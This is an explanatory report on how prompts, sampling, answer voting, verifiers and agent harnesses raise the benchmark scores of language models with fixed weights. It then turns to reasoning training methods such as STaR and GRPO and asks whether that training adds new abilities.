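# Sudden gains in AI capability from prompting and scaffolding on fixed models

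## What can change while a model's weights stay fixed

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that takes text as input and produces more text. Developers usually improve on a model by training a new one, but an existing model's test score can also rise, sometimes several-fold, when someone writes a better prompt, chooses better among its answers or builds a better program around it. These gains need no further training, so they can come at any time after the model's release, including from people who had no part in building it.

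### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. A 300-token answer takes 300 of these rounds.

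The arithmetic that turns the input into probabilities uses a large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. The weights start out random, and the training program adjusts them little by little so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever token came next in the training text. Later stages of training adjust them again, for instance towards answers that people rate highly. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, which is what this report means by a fixed model.

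When a model's weights are fixed, the same input gives the same probabilities. Any later change must come from the text that goes in or from what people and programs do with the text that comes out.

The prompt is the text given to the model, including any instructions and worked examples. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of systems built on language models, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that a frozen model behaves quite differently depending on the instructions, examples, retrieved documents and tool descriptions it receives. They add that a better prompt improves how someone poses a task but does not reliably supply knowledge the model lacks.

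Because a model's output is drawn at random, a second run on the same prompt can give a different answer. The number of samples can therefore also change, as can the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, studied Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained further on public code. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred, because a hundred attempts are more likely to include a right answer when they are more varied.

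When a model generates many samples, the rule for choosing among them can greatly affect its score. A Codex variant named Codex-S solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample each. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they instead kept a sample that passed the problem's tests, it solved 77.5%. The last rule is a kind of cheating, since the same tests define success, but it shows how often the samples included a correct answer that the log-probability rule failed to select.

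A model can only emit text, so it cannot by itself open a file or look anything up. To give it tools, a program scans the output for text in the form of a command, runs the command, and pastes the result into the next input. The model also has no memory between calls, so a program has to store earlier text and put it back into the input. Since models accept only so much text at once, the program has to drop or condense some of it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a typical program, which checks after every tool result whether the accumulated text has grown past a threshold and, if so, condenses it. All of this runs inside a loop that calls the model repeatedly until some condition ends the run.

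The harness is the program that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Older sources call it a "scaffold". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that the literature has no settled definition. They exclude the weights, the training data and the thing the system works on, such as the code under repair. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes an example from the documentation for Anthropic's coding product: "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it." The distinction between model and harness is a little less clear in practice, because developers now train some models with a particular harness in mind, and such a model may do worse in another.

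### One bug, with and without a harness

SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 tasks, each of which is to fix a bug in one of 12 published Python packages. The model receives a user's bug report, and its fix counts if the package's tests pass afterwards. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to do these tasks. The model is old now, but the comparison is unusually clean because the weights stayed the same throughout.

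In a bare model call, the model receives the bug report and writes a fix in one attempt. It has no copy of the package, so it must guess the file names and the code around the fault. Yang and colleagues' simplest baseline also gave the model some of the code. A search program pasted the files whose wording best matched the report into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch from those. The model couldn't correct the search program if it picked the wrong file, and it couldn't test the patch before submitting it. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 bugs, this baseline fixed 8, or 2.67%.

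SWE-agent is a harness in which the model does the same job one command at a time. The first prompt contains the bug report, instructions, a description of the available commands and a worked demonstration. The model replies with brief reasoning and one command. Usually it starts by writing a script that reproduces the bug, or by searching the package for a term from the report. For a search, the harness returns a summary of the matches or, if there are more than 50, a suggestion to narrow the query. The model then opens a file, and the harness shows 100 lines of it.

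In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model is working on a 3,093-line file that handles equations to be solved in whole numbers. The displayed code assigns a type to an equation without checking that its powers match. The model writes that the code needs this check and issues a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The harness runs a syntax checker before accepting any edit. If the edit would break the file, the harness discards it and returns the error with the affected lines before and after the edit, and the model tries again. Otherwise, the harness shows the new version. The model then runs the script again and often makes another edit. To keep the input short, the harness reduces every result older than the last five to a single line. The run ends when the model issues the submit command or when the bill reaches $4, in which case the harness submits whatever edits exist.

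With this setup, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 54 of the 300 bugs, or 18.00%. When Yang and colleagues replaced their special commands with a plain Linux command line, the model fixed 11.00%. So more than half of the gain came from letting the model act and look at the results, and the rest came from commands that suited it better. Each solved bug cost an average of $1.67 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for the bare baseline.

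Adding a tool can lower a model's score. One version of the search command showed matches one at a time, as a text editor does. The model tended to page through every match, using up its budget or context window, and it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

People who test models for dangerous abilities use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do, by any means from prompting to light further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes the aim as unlocking a trained model's latent abilities. Its methods range from prompts that encourage planning to set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. "Elicitation gain" has a narrower meaning here, the rise in a fixed model's measured performance when only the prompt,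 the sampling or the harness changes. The gain from the bare baseline to SWE-agent was about 15 percentage points.

Latent capability is performance that a model could reach with some available technique but does not show with the one in use. Anyone who tested GPT-4 Turbo with only the bare baseline would have missed most of what it could do on these bugs. People discover a latent capability by finding a technique that elicits it, since nobody can identify one by inspecting the weights. Failing to find such a technique is only weak evidence that the capability is absent.

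### How a score comes about

A benchmark, such as SWE-bench or HumanEval, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex, has 164 short programming problems, each with several tests that a correct program must pass. A score also depends on the protocol, meaning the fixed prompt, harness, attempt limit and scoring rule under which the benchmark is run.

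A recent experiment shows how much can hang on the protocol. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five current models through three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of the two levels he used, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best harness and the worst. That figure leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled. If the spoiled runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. A bookkeeping choice thus halves the result, which is why the scoring rule belongs in the protocol alongside the prompt and the harness. (The simplest of the three harnesses also came with a different set of tools, so the design of the loop may not account for the whole gap.)

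The attempt limit has its own notation. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance of at least one success rises quickly with more tries. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has about a 96% chance of solving the task at least once in 64 independent tries. The table below includes this 5% case and three values of p from problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples from HumanEval.

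| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 27% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. If the second attempt starts from the error message of the first, it no longer applies. It also assumes that p is known. In practice researchers have to estimate p from a limited number of samples, and putting the estimate straight into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

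1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain no correct one, so the whole expression is the share that contain at least one.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average, across tasks, of the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. It can't be calculated from the average single-sample success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. The main Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had the same 28.8% chance of being solved, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The remaining 30% must have been problems on which the model almost never succeeded. Repeated sampling therefore helps a great deal on tasks that a model solves occasionally, but not on tasks it cannot solve at all.

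A scaling curve is a fitted line that relates performance to training compute, model size or data. Chen and colleagues fitted one to Codex and found that error at predicting unseen code fell by about 9% with each doubling of the model's size.

A discontinuity is a jump well ahead of the earlier trend, often measured in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden advances in the history of technology, gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

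Whether gains on a fixed model are discontinuities matters because of a long-running dispute about how AI will advance. Some writers expected abrupt jumps, while others expected steady growth, possibly very fast. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments of 2008 as a source of the first view and defends the later loss of confidence in it. AI Impacts studied the question partly because people disagree about it and partly because the answer affects which research and precautions are worth pursuing now. Gains without training seem to support the first view, since a model's score can multiply when someone puts it in a new harness months after its release. AI could be advancing by a jump in such cases, or people could be finding out late what a steadily improving line of models was already able to do.

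## Written-out reasoning and repeated sampling

Two of the easiest ways to raise a fixed model's score are to have it write out its reasoning before answering, and to ask it the same question many times and choose among the answers. In 2022, using both raised a Google model's score on a test of school arithmetic from 17.9% to 74.4%, without tools or changes to its weights.

### Showing the model worked examples

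Researchers often put a few example questions and answers in a prompt before the main question, so that the model continues the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept this format and changed only the example answers. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The answer in an ordinary prompt is just 11, but the paper's version writes out the steps first: Roger started with 5 balls, "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 tennis ...", and 5 plus 6 is 11.

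After the examples, the model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Given examples without working, the model answered 27. Given examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

Wei and colleagues' hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had introduced. They used the same eight hand-written examples for every problem and always took the model's most probable next token, so each problem got one attempt. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 15.6% to 46.9%, and a later Codex model from 19.7%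 to 63.1%. The previous record was 55%, from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on such problems and paired with a second model that judged its solutions.

The gains were much smaller on easy problems, and on single-step problems the worked examples helped very little or lowered the score. Small models mostly gained little or nothing on any of the tests.

Wei and colleagues also read some of the chains of thought written by LaMDA, another Google model. Of 50 that led to a right answer, 48 were sound and two reached the answer by luck. Of 50 that led to a wrong answer, 23 were almost correct, with a slip such as a wrong sum or a missing step. Using a program to redo the arithmetic in PaLM's chains raised PaLM's GSM8K score only slightly, to 58.6%, so most of its remaining errors were not in calculation.

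The choice of examples still mattered. Three people separately wrote workings for the same questions, and every set beat the ordinary prompt on every dataset compared. But on a task that asks whether a coin still shows heads after several people each flip it or leave it alone, one person's examples gave 99.6% accuracy and another's gave 71.4%, against 50.0% for the ordinary prompt. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members could not write a working prompt, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If the third had not tried, the team might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

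### Asking for the working in one sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They gave the model the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then called the model again with the question, its reasoning, and an unfinished phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A short program took the first number that followed as the answer. The baseline prompt contained only the question and the answer phrase.

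This raised a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. Eight examples without working raised the same model's GSM8K score only to 15.6%, while eight with working raised it to 48.7%, so most of the benefit of worked examples comes from the working.

Kojima and colleagues then tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added sentence. So a sentence helps if it leads the model to write out steps, but some do this much better than others. "Let's think step by step" scored highest of the 16, so its MultiArith score may slightly overstate how well it works.

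The sentence did not help on every benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, sometimes because the model's reasoning ended with several acceptable options instead of one. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need a few facts, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues changed the baseline's answer phrase to "The answer is", the baseline rose to 54.3% and almost all of the gain disappeared. The same change raised the GSM8K baseline only from 10.4% to 12.5%, so the baseline's wording explains little of the arithmetic gain.

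### Why written steps help

Tests by Wei and colleagues indicate that written-out reasoning helps because the model writes down intermediate results before it commits to an answer. A model does a full round of arithmetic for every token, so extra text also gives it more computation. To test whether this alone explained the gain, they prompted the model to write a row of dots, as long as the equation that the problem needed, before its answer. The score stayed about where it was with ordinary examples. It also stayed there when the working came after the answer, which counts against the idea that the examples merely help the model draw on relevant knowledge. When the model wrote only an equation, it did better on problems of one or two steps but not much better on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is a large part of the difficulty.

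The structure of the model suggests why. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer the model can work on all the tokens at once, but each layer needs the results of the one before. A model with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 stages of work in sequence before it produces a token, however long the problem is. When the model writes an intermediate result and reads it back, the last layer's result becomes available to the first layer, and another 100 stages can build on it. A dot can't carry a result this way because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

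Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, made this precise for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, which limits the numbers to a finite set. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the answers directly for inputs of every length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. For each task, one modest transformer is enough if it writes out the steps. For an expression such as (2 + 3) × 4 − 6, each step does one operation and copies the rest, giving 5 × 4 − 6, then 20 − 6, then 14. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can do this for expressions of any length. Feng and colleagues describe the written steps as increasing the model's "effective depth" in proportion to the number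 of steps.

They also trained transformers on these tasks and on two other problems that break down into smaller ones. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Models that learned from written solutions could solve the problems and did well on inputs longer than those in training.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add in general. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens that the model may write before its answer. If CoT(t(n)) stands for all the problems that some transformer can solve within that limit, then

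TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left-hand side contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The proof constructs a transformer that carries out one step of the machine for each token it writes. The right-hand side contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can solve only problems in this set.

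The problems a transformer can solve depend on how t(n), the number of intermediate tokens, grows. With no intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a small class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. If t(n) grows like the logarithm of n, little changes, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where so few tokens help. If t(n) grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. If t(n) can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

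These theorems rest on widely believed but unproven assumptions about which classes of problems differ, and the constructions use a slightly idealised transformer. The theorems also concern what some choice of weights could do, and don't establish that training finds those weights or that a prompt brings the ability out. Feng and colleagues explicitly don't address the effect of prompts. The impossibility results don't apply directly to a problem about apples, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a three-step sum may well fit within PaLM's layers. The theory makes it plausible that written steps would help a model with fixed weights, and it fits the failure of the dots, but it doesn't predict a rise from 17.9% to 56.9%.

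### Voting among many answers

A single chain of thought often goes wrong in one place, and another sample from the same model may not go wrong there. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use this to choose an answer:

1. Give the model a prompt with worked examples, followed by the question.
2. Draw m chains of thought at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
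3. Take the final answer from each chain and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

The method returns the most common final answer among the sampled chains. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bicycle trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. PaLM's most probable chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled chains used different calculations to reach the correct answer, 25 miles.

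With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and a later Codex model's from 60.1% to 78.0%. (Wei and colleagues' paper gives PaLM's starting score as 56.9%.) Voting also worked when Kojima and colleagues' single sentence replaced the examples, raising PaLM's score from 43.0% to 69.2%. Taking 40 samples means generating 40 times as much text, but Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10, which usually capture most of the gain.

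They also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it. With a correction for length, this gave 74.1%, practically the same as a plain vote, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all its chains. These probabilities did not distinguish good solutions from bad ones, which is also why the log-probability rule did so much worse than the tests in the Codex experiment. Agreement between samples is a better guide, since the model was right more often on problems where more of the samples agreed.

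Whether a vote helps on a question depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single sample is more likely to be wrong than right, but in 40 samples the right answer should get about 16 votes and each wrong one about 4, so the right answer nearly always wins.

Now suppose that the right answer still has 40% but one wrong answer has 45%, perhaps because a particular mistake is easy to make. The other 15% is spread over many rare answers. In 40 samples, the right answer would get 16 votes on average and the wrong one 18. The right answer can still win by luck, but luck matters less as the number of samples grows. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

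| Number of samples | Right 40%, six wrong answers at 10% each | Right 40%, one wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 40 | 99% | 37% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 14% |

Even when a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, taking a few samples helps a little because the vote discards rare answers. Beyond that, each extra sample makes the common mistake more likely to win. A benchmark contains both questions like this and questions where the most common answer is right. Voting raises the overall score if the second kind is more frequent, as it evidently was for PaLM on GSM8K. LaMDA scored 8.2% both with a single answer and with a vote on a task that asks for the last letters of four words in order.

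Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, because two correct proofs or computer programs rarely match word for word.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

In the unfavourable case, five samples contain at least one right answer 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. A method that could recognise a right answer would succeed where the vote fails. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, called a verifier, to do this. Their system writes many candidate solutions and keeps the one the verifier ranks highest. In figures reprinted by Kojima and colleagues, a GPT-3 with further training on word problems solved 33% of GSM8K by itself and 55% with a verifier. This kind of gain does need training, though most of it can go into the verifier rather than the model that writes the solutions.

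Some problems include a way to check candidate answers. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the rule. His system ran the programs on the example pairs and selected among them by how well they reproduced those pairs. A program that gets the examples right can still fail on the new grid, but such failures are much less common than wrong guesses. Even if only one program in 2,000 were correct, 8,000 samples would include a correct one about 98% of the time.

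The method reached 50% on the public test set. Greenblatt also showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text, included examples of careful step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, and had the model revise some of its programs. He reports that these additions substantially improved the result over sampling 8,000 programs alone. The system took about six days of his work as well as the computation, according to his account on the website of his employer, Redwood Research.

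ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, credits him with 43% for a run with 2,048 programs per puzzle. It argues that accuracy will keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as something outside the model can verify the answers. If the two runs are comparable, two doublings, from 2,048 programs to about 8,000, added 7 points, or 3.5 points per doubling. Each further gain of 3.5 points would require as much computation as all the sampling before it.

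Mathematical proofs have no example pairs to test them against, so a model has to check them. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. The model writes a proof, a verification step looks for errors, and the model revises the proof in response, with each round adding more model calls. Huang and Yang put much of their effort into the verifier, because poor feedback is a known weakness of systems in which models correct their own work. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models. The baseline scores, from runs that already used extra computation on each answer, were 31.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% for xAI's Grok-4 and 38.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

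Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so their training data cannot have contained its problems. This argument doesn't apply to GPT-5. Six problems are a very small test, but luck is unlikely to explain why both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 solved five of them.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) addresses cases where the most common answer is wrong. Land's system attempts tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. It produces candidate answers separately by reasoning in text, reasoning about images and writing code, so that the same mistake is less likely to appear in all of them. A judge model then reads all the chains of thought in one long prompt and compares them. Land reports that the judge reliably finds correct answers that only a minority of the candidates give.

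The system scored 72.9% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize keeps mostly secret, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle, and 76.1% on the public puzzles, at $19.69 each. In February 2026, the 72.9% was the highest score on the verified leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%. Land compares his whole system with the best standalone models, not with a single model under a plainer prompt, so the 18.7-point lead isn't strictly an elicitation gain.

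Land also found that repeated revision made his results worse because the candidates became more alike, but revision was central to Huang and Yang's success. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A checker can often find the faulty line in a proof, and the solver can fix it and keep the rest. A solver who has guessed the wrong rule for a puzzle usually needs a new idea, and revising the old idea makes finding a new one less likely.

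A high score on ARC-AGI-1 no longer requires elaborate search. By July 2026 a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had reached 97.5%, according to the benchmark's organisers. That is nearly twice what Greenblatt got from 8,000 programs per puzzle, though the two results may not be on the same set of puzzles. Models can now score this high without elaborate search partly because developers train them to write long chains of thought without being prompted to.

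## From prompted to trained reasoning

A prompt improves only the calls that include it. If a model does better when it writes out its steps, its developer would rather train it to do so every time. This training requires many worked solutions, which are expensive to write by hand, and most collections of questions include only the answers. In 2022 researchers showed that a model could write the solutions itself if a program discarded those that reached wrong answers. Related methods now produce reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked.

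### Training a model on its own successes

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. Their method is a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in a prompt and have the model answer every question with written reasoning.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. Train the original model on what remains.
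4. Repeat with the newly trained model until accuracy stops rising.

A question the model never gets right adds nothing to the training data, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so the example looked as if the model had found the solution unaided.

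The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a small public model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. A GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, trained on the answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-J's score only from 3.0% to 3.1%, but the prompted model still produced enough correct solutions to learn from, and STaR raised its score to 10.7%.

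The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time and some bad reasoning gets through. Sampling at a higher temperature to collect more solutions made the trained models worse, because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. The method also only works if the model already has some ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on addition.

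Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weights should move in the direction given by the average of

reward × ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its output, and ∇ log p is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the average. STaR likewise discards wrong answers.

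### Rewards that a program can check

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to use a chain of thought, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the reward, and it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

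*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's own method. Its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions or follow instructions. DeepSeek gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that simple rules set the reward. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones or ran the model's code, and the model received a further reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer in the required format.

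The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, draws a group of answers to the same question and compares them. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, so training raises its probability more strongly. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. With GRPO, unlike STaR, the model also learns from wrong answers, but only on questions where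 at least one attempt succeeds.

R1-Zero did very well on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school pupils. Its answers also grew longer during training, though nobody had asked for that. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that longer chains of reasoning are right more often on average, so they are rewarded more often. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

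For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then had the model generate many solutions, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 examples that combined these with other material. This step resembles STaR but on a much larger scale. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Yue and colleagues, R1 was the first model with published weights to match or surpass o1.

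The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and competitive programming. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this reliance on checkable answers a fundamental constraint and tries to train models from demonstrations instead.

### Whether the training adds abilities

A higher score after such training could mean that the model solves new problems or solves the same ones more reliably. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained model. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced its coverage, the range of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

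Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and the 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3.1, with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics. They drew up to 128 samples per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others, including AIME. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models improved faster as k grew, caught up within tens or hundreds of samples, and ended higher. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. The curves were similar for programming and for problems with pictures.

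In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and tested it at several stages. The table gives its scores on the problems used for training and on 821 similar problems kept for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
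| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on the test problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. Most of the drop in coverage came later, when the model was still improving quickly on its training problems but hardly at all on new ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from overtraining on 2,000 problems.

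The two models also solve mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. When Yue and colleagues gave the base model some of the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, it assigned them probabilities as high as those of the likelier part of its own output. They conclude that the training makes existing reasoning easier to sample but adds no new reasoning. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole curve above the base model's.

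One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the base model had solved. At least one solution was valid for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one unclear AIME case. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program that passes a set of tests is very hard to guess.

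Wen and colleagues examined guessing on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model again caught up when only answers were scored, but when reasoning was scored too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more informative because those questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was slight on two easier benchmarks, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

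Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that a valid chain of thought ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. If α is greater than β, valid chains have a positive advantage on average and invalid ones a negative advantage, even though the reward depends directly only on the answer. The argument covers the training questions and doesn't guarantee improvement on others. The experiment also relied on an 8-billion-weight model, distilled from a later version of R1, to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran this judge several times per solution and checked some verdicts by hand, but it may still favour solutions written in a familiar style.

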